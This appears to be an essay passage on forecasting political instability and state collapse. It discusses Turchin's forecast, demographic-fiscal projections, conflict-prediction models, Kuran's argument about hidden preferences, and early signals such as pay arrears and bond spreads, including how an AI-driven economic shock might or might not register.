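Some researchers try to predict instability much further ahead. In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Peter Turchin predicted that the following decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe, with a peak around 2020. He based the prediction on the same pressures that go into the Political Stress Index.

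In a 2020 review, *The 2010 Structural-Demographic Forecast for the 2010–2020 Decade*, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Turchin deserves credit for publishing his prediction ten years earlier, when few people expected such unrest.

The success is less informative than it looks, though. Turchin gave no probability and set no threshold for failure, and he judged the result himself. Protest also increased in many countries with quite different wages and elites, so a wider cause may have been responsible. Georgescu also found that the index stayed flat with real American data on elites, which adds to the doubt. Above all, Turchin forecast instability in general. A decade of riots is much less severe than state collapse, which the United States did not come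 close to.

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, a group at Oxford, expect trouble to develop more slowly. *Using AI to model future societal instability* examines the United States, Sweden, India and China up to 2050, starting from the share of people aged 15 to 64, whose taxes pay for pensions and health care. In China that share will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with at most four points in the United States and about two in Sweden and India. The researchers forecast a fiscal crisis in China, a need for more tax revenue in India, and stability in Sweden. They expect the United States to be stable too, partly because investors everywhere want dollars, though its politicians will have to deal with the cost of pensions.

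This forecast does not directly conflict with Turchin's, although Zeng and colleagues present it as an alternative. The United States could have riots while its government remains solvent, for example. Turchin's forecast is about sudden political crises, while theirs is about tensions or changes of political direction that may build up gradually.

Their simple method extends the last three years of each country's revenue and spending in a straight line and assumes no large shocks, such as a financial crisis or a major war. In 2023 they also gave their data to the language model Claude, and they say its answer overlaps with theirs. But in Claude's figures for China, revenue falls from 26 to 23 per cent of GDP and spending from 35 to 31, so the deficit shrinks slightly, which hardly suggests a fiscal crisis.

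Straight-line projections leave out shocks such as rapid AI-driven change. AI could make up for China's missing workers or shrink its tax base, but a forecast based on the number of working-age people would be the same in either case.

### What each kind of model would miss

The task force's model would probably react too late. Suppose that white-collar workers lose their jobs in 2027 and that national politics splits into hostile blocs in 2028. Coders would score 2028 during 2029, and the model would then produce a warning for 2030. If the crisis came in 2029, the warning would arrive during it. The job losses would not enter the calculation, because regime type changes only after politics has deteriorated. This timetable also assumes that someone resumes updating the Polity data.

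Models that forecast from past violence would give no warning until people started to die. They might then forecast the following months well, but by that point a government would have lost most of its chance to prevent the crisis.

News-based forecasts could change within weeks, though not necessarily in the right direction. Conflictforecast was trained on news reporting since 1989 to identify topics that tend to precede violence. Articles about AI and redundancies would share much of their vocabulary with ordinary business news, which may well have been associated with peace in the past. A large increase in such articles could therefore leave the estimated risk unchanged or even lower it.

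Models that use average income have a different blind spot, since AI could raise output while it reduces pay.

Breakdown is hardest to predict statistically in rich democracies, because so few of them have broken down. Adding variables or using a better algorithm would not provide more examples to learn from.

### Kuran's case against predicting revolutions

The economist Timur Kuran doubts that better data would solve the problem of predicting revolutions. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part, because people in a repressive state hide what they really think. As a result, neither the government nor the opposition knows how much support a revolt would have.

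Each person also has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. In a town of ten people, the thresholds might be 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests regardless, but that is only 10 per cent of the town, so no one else joins. If a bad day at work lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10, that person joins too, and each new protester brings in the next until nine of the ten are protesting.

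The two towns are almost identical, and an opinion poll could not reveal the difference because people would lie to the pollster. After a revolution in one town, the survivors would list the grievances they thought had made it inevitable, but the same grievances existed in the town where nothing happened.

This is a strong argument against predicting the date of an uprising. It is weaker against ranking countries by risk, because widespread hidden anger lowers many thresholds at once and makes a cascade more likely, whoever starts it. Jack Goldstone made a similar reply in the 1990s, arguing that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989–91 from the condition of the communist states. That was easier to say afterwards, but his later work with the task force showed that a model could usefully rank countries for at least a decade. The Arab uprisings then lent some support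 to Kuran's argument.

Kuran's argument also covers only some of the ways a regime can fall. Popular uprisings removed about a tenth of the autocrats in Svolik's data. The argument applies less to civil wars, which need armed organisations that outsiders can sometimes see forming, and to democracies, where people have less reason to hide their opinions. But it fits coups rather well, because soldiers also wait to see what other soldiers will do.

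AI surveillance could make collapse even harder for outsiders to forecast. People who fear that a machine reads their messages will hide their opinions more carefully, and protests that might have revealed the public mood will not take place. The state might then look calm for longer and fall with less warning, although its security service could see more than anyone else.

Forecasts can also change events. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* points out that a published prediction can affect public opinion and government decisions. A warning might lead a government to compromise and prevent the crisis, in which case a good forecast would be counted as a false alarm. It might also frighten lenders and cause the crisis.

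### The series that would move first

An AI shock would show up in some monthly or weekly figures long before a country's regime score changed. The obvious candidates are entry-level hiring, payroll tax receipts, late pay for public employees, government borrowing rates, and protest counts.

Researchers have tested protest counts most directly. The counts did not improve the task force's forecasts, but those forecasts looked two years ahead. ACLED uses recent protests and riots to forecast violence over the coming months, and Conflictforecast uses them in its local forecasts. Even weekly counts may come too late. Nepal's prime minister resigned five days after the social media ban, and Madagascar's president left less than three weeks after the first march.

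Thomas Chadefaux's *Market Anticipations of Conflict Onsets* (2017) used government bond yields from 1816 to 2007 to estimate how likely investors thought wars were. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war began and to react with surprise afterwards, and their predictions did not improve over those two centuries.

That result concerns wars. Investors may be better at spotting fiscal stress, since it directly affects whether they are repaid. The usual measure is the bond spread, the extra interest a state pays compared with a very safe borrower. Spreads change daily. They also give false alarms about state collapse. The Greek spread passed 30 percentage points in 2012, but the state survived. Some of the weakest states have no traded bonds at all.

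In a rich country, entry-level hiring would probably change first, and American payroll records already show the change month by month. But hiring measures the size of the shock, not the country's ability to withstand it. Payroll tax receipts have the same limitation, although they more directly reflect the government's loss of revenue. In most poor countries, few people have jobs that would appear in either series.

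Pay arrears are perhaps the most promising signal for poor states, because they occur when a shortage of money reaches the people who keep the state working. A government that owes its soldiers three months' wages has a more urgent problem than one whose debt has risen by ten percentage points of GDP. But such a government has strong reasons to hide the arrears, so the first reports may come from local journalists or the soldiers themselves.

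The task force, Conflictforecast and ACLED do not list hiring, payroll tax, pay arrears or bond spreads among their models' inputs. The economic measures that the task force tried and rejected were slow annual ones, so monthly data could still do better. A fair test of these signals would have to include countries where they appeared and nothing followed. A researcher who looked only at Sri Lanka in 2022 would conclude that a bond crisis brings down a president, overlooking the many governments that default and stay in office.

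Fast-moving data would be most useful combined with a slow-moving ranking of vulnerable countries. Suppose the task force's list still worked as well as it did before 2005, when a listed country had a 7 per cent chance of an onset of instability, and suppose that unpaid soldiers tripled the odds. The chance would rise to about 18 per cent, and a ministry that acted on every such case would still respond to about four false alarms for each real onset.
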